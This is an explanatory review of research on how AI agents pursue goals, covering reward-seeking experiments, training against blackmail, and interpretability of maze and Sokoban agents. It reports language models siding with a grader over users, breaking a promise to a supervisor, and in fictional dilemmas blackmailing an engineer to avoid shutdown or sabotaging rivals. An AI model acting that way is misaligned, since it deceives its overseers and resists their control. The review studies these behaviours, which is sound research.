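A high score is good evidence that a system can find an aim and keep pursuing it as the rules change. It is also strong evidence that the system isn't relying on a stored table of moves, because the designers built environments that nobody had seen before. It is much weaker evidence of what else the system might want, since a model that enjoyed winning, one that wanted to please its testers and one that did whatever its prompt implied could all get the same score.

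### Pleasing the grader

In most reinforcement learning for language models, an automated grader scores the model's output. A model can earn high scores by trying to do what its users and developers want, or by working out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, just as seeking the coin and running right did while the coin was at the end of the level.

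To test whether a model sides with the grader or with users, the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. A capable model that was simply told the grader wanted something unusual might suspect a test and behave accordingly. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

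The documents must describe a grader whose preference conflicts with another party's. When earlier trials described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties shared it, so a change in the models' style did not show whom they were trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

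They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and an invented European law against one another, so later stages had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

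In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues generally compare such rates by their log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit. On that scale the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

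The late version could both keep its promise and break it, so lack of ability can't explain these results. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that the late version had absorbed the documents better than the early one, and found none of them adequate. The finding applies to unreleased stages of one model on particular tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some other programming tests.

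The method resembles Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the mouse. The task stays the same while the consequences of each action change, at least as the model understands them, and the late version changes its behaviour accordingly. By that standard, its pursuit of the grader's approval generalises well, which is a problem for the developers because this is not the goal they wanted it to learn. Højmark and colleagues also point out that where there is no grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what the developers want.

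### Which training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of training makes good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these dilemmas. The researchers then trained it further on various sets of examples, measuring the size of each set in tokens, or pieces of words.

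| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Although the AI in the advice material only talks to a person and never has to act in a dilemma itself, this material worked as well as 28 times as much material showing good behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19 per cent.

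A low rate of misbehaviour on a test that resembles a system's training is weak evidence about how it will behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never used blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The experimental model trained on advice also did better than those trained on dilemmas in an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour.

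In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a different name, so its good behaviour depended partly on a detail that should not have mattered.

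In these experiments too, good behaviour is consistent with more than one goal. A model might behave well because it accepts the reasons it has learned, or because it recognises a test and expects good behaviour to score well. Most of the experiments used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it, but they might still have found the situation suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

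### When variety favours the wrong goal

Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety in training helped. They added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary conversations about harmful requests. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were never useful in those conversations. This fits the results from CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

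But variety in training can also strengthen a goal that nobody intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that training reinforces a pattern of thought to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a widely applicable pattern gets reinforced in more circumstances than a narrow one.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that training rewards 1,000 actions, spread evenly over *N* environments, and that a strategy's final strength is its initial strength multiplied by the number of times it earns a reward. A habit that works in only one environment can earn 1000/*N* rewards. Working out what the grader wants succeeds everywhere, so it can earn all 1,000. Then

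final strength of grader-pleasing / final strength of the habit = *N* × (the same ratio at the start).

If grader-pleasing starts out 100 times weaker, the habit wins when there are ten environments, and grader-pleasing wins when there are 1,000.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold reduction in its initial probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

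In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a general framework for such questions, called Trait Selection Decomposition (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They have checked it on several training procedures and models, and want it to provide a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Such measurements could show whether variety favours reward-seeking in real training as it does in the toy model.

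Training in varied environments favours whichever strategy earns rewards in all of them. In CoinRun, that strategy was going to the coin, because the reward moved with the coin and running right stopped working. Developers can't use the same remedy against reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues explain, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will earn high rewards wherever the grader assigns them. More environments would expose such a model only if the grader scored behaviour wrongly in some of them and the developers noticed.

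## Inspecting the internals of trained agents

If a model whose goal is to help its users always behaves like one whose goal is to get high scores, no behavioural test can tell them apart, though they might still differ internally. Similarly, a robot that finds its charger in every room may have a map and a plan, or only a large set of habits that produce the same movements. Trained neural networks are easier to inspect than brains because researchers can record and change any of a network's activations, the numbers it computes from each input.

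### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as which way a box will move next. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k* and chooses the answer with the highest score,

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *g* is the list of activations and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself. As a check, they can train the same probe on the network's raw input. If it does much worse there, the network must have done some of the work.

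A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. For example, adding *w*ₖ to *g* raises the score for *k*, so a network that uses what the probe reads should now act as if *k* were true. This is stronger evidence, because changing something that merely accompanies the cause of an action should not affect the action, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't make it rain. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions as valuable for this reason, but warns that their effects depend heavily on which layer of the network researchers change, how strongly they change it and which inputs they use.

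### The cheese in the maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that had partly learned the wrong goal. It was one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the network reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict the outcome 82 per cent of the time from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, so nearby cheese seemed to attract the network even when the route to it was long. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

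The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, activity followed the cheese's position. The researchers copied these 11 channels' activations from one maze into another. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese.

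This control was only partial. It was hard to steer the agent to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The researchers' edit may have sent the network to the wrong place by changing its record of where the cheese was, rather than by changing its goal. This explanation also fits the result of another edit. When they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the network often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. The study therefore located part of the network's record of where the cheese is, separate from the route, but not whatever makes the network approach cheese.

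### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Later work looked for plans inside agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns to play Sokoban well by model-free training, which means it isn't given a model of the game. Its layers keep the layout of the board, with a set of activations for each square, and it carries information from one move to the next.

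In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way a box would next leave it and from which side the player would next enter it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Combined, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in a level.

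The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the first route sent a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked, but a longer route that worked soon replaced the first. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one box's route switched to a different target.

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They used the probes' weights to mark the short route as unused and the long route's first square as used, and counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the player's route succeeded between 90 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route between 56 and 81 per cent. Edits of similar size from untrained probes had an average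 success rate of at most 34 per cent.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. Other probes also predicted fairly well but had almost no effect when used to edit the network. The prediction scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall if a probe misses cases or gives false alarms.

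| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in which boxes will move | 86 | 49% |
| Directions in which the player will move | 72 | 7% |
| The next box | 74 | 6% |
| The next target | 54 | 5% |

Many edits to box movements failed because the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers allowed any alternative direction that avoided an obvious trap, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. Older definitions of goal-directed behaviour required this kind of persistence, but here the disturbance is inside the system.

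The player also sometimes walked in circles near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved faster than at other times. Making the network wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles, so most of them were apparently a way to gain time to plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. They could read the plan without a probe, because high activity at a square in a particular channel means a box there will move in that channel's direction. Of the network's 96 main channels, 59 carry such plans. Stopping these 59 from carrying information between moves reduced the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the other 37.

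The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time in the channel's direction, so they encode where each push takes a box, which is part of a world model. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it so that another can form. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the network extended the route through the wall. If two routes compete for one box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The 2024 study had used probes to look for a comparison between rival plans and found none, so a failed search with probes is weak evidence that something is absent.

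### Levels unlike those in training

The network had trained on levels with four boxes and fixed walls. Bush and colleagues show that it also formed workable routes on boards with five or six boxes, and replaced a route when a new wall blocked it partway through a level. It formed routes on boards with no player, where no move was possible, though some of these later faded. These are individual examples, so they show that the planning can carry over to new conditions but not how often it does.

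In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on larger boards. Its last stage accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so they replaced it with a simpler readout that chose the same move about 78 per cent of the time. With this readout, the network solved 221 of 486 puzzles that fitted the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The readout may have caused some of the failures. On simple zigzag levels, the network succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it had to compute.

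The 2025 study traced such failures to activity that fades as a route gets longer. As a simplified illustration, suppose each extension passes on 80 per cent of the activity. After 15 squares,

0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.04,

so only 4 per cent remains. Multiplying the connections by 1.2 raises the 80 per cent to 96, and then 54 per cent remains. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112 per cent, and the activity grows instead of fading.

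In the real network, a factor of 1.2 was enough to solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares, and a level of another design at up to 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, the activity on one 40-by-40 level became chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop. The original network's method was suitable for larger boards, but its connections were too weak, so it failed because of limited competence rather than a different goal. An observer who only watched it fail might have concluded that it had just memorised tricks for small boards.

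### A language model on a grid

Much less is known about how a language model pursues a goal. Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for others to run and examine, moved through grids, and they also inspected its internals. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and moved up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, and wall density ranged from 0 (an open floor) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of width and density, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each.

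The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in full mazes. Reflecting a grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. The model's success therefore didn't depend on a habit such as moving up and right.

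But these changes are mild, because the model could see the entire new grid and its moves worked as before. When the researchers hid many of the squares until the model came near them, it doubled back needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. It did so even though squares stayed visible once revealed and it had a record of its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls.

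In other tests, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths. The model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key.

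With about 100 pairs of runs, the drop in success amounts to roughly four runs and could easily be chance. The attraction to the key is harder to explain by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

They then recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned, and trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from them. The resulting map was about 75 per cent accurate before reasoning and 60 per cent after. The map was coarse: the probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label and was poor at finding walls. Its top prediction for the goal's location was still within two squares of the true location on average, even on the largest grids. A linear probe reached only 39 per cent accuracy on grids where the more powerful probe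 reached 76, which makes it harder to say how much of the map was in the model and how much the probe computed.

On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal, which behaviour alone could not have shown. But two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some of this agreement would arise by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map overall (87 per cent against 83), so the model evidently used information that the probe had missed.

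Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not base later guesses on earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after. It predicted five moves in a row better from the activations before reasoning, but was still right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.25⁵), though this is a low standard because routes often continue in a straight line. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and the longer plan harder.

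The interventions gave little support to the claim that the model uses this map. The researchers took pairs of seven-by-seven grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one grid to the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers together always did. But copying every layer's activations for the grid's text is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so that result reveals little about how the model stores the map. The evidence from Sokoban is much stronger, because edits to particular squares produced particular routes.

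### Whether the goal is separate from the means

The Sokoban network shows that an agent trained without a world model can learn part of one and use it, though a few examples can't prove that flexible behaviour requires a world model. The proofs about agents establish only that a sufficiently capable policy contains the information, and leave open whether the policy uses it. The known part of the Sokoban network's model covers pushes and walls. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

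The evidence for a separate goal is more mixed. The Sokoban network records target positions and routes in different channels, and the same connections build routes to targets wherever they are. This partly separates the goal from the means of reaching it. But the rule that boxes belong on targets is part of the connections that start routes at targets. None of these experiments required the network to push boxes anywhere else, so they don't show whether it could use what it learned about pushing for another purpose.

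Its preference for short routes is even less separate. Training penalised every step, and the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished routes for a box, 13 and seven steps long, each with two squares still to fill in, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network favours whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. An observer who had seen only ordinary play would probably have concluded that the network aimed to save steps.

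Researchers have also tried to transfer a goal directly. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot-control models, replaced some of a model's internal representations with ones from a run with a different instruction. The model's actions changed, but the experiment did not show that they shifted usefully towards the other instruction's target.
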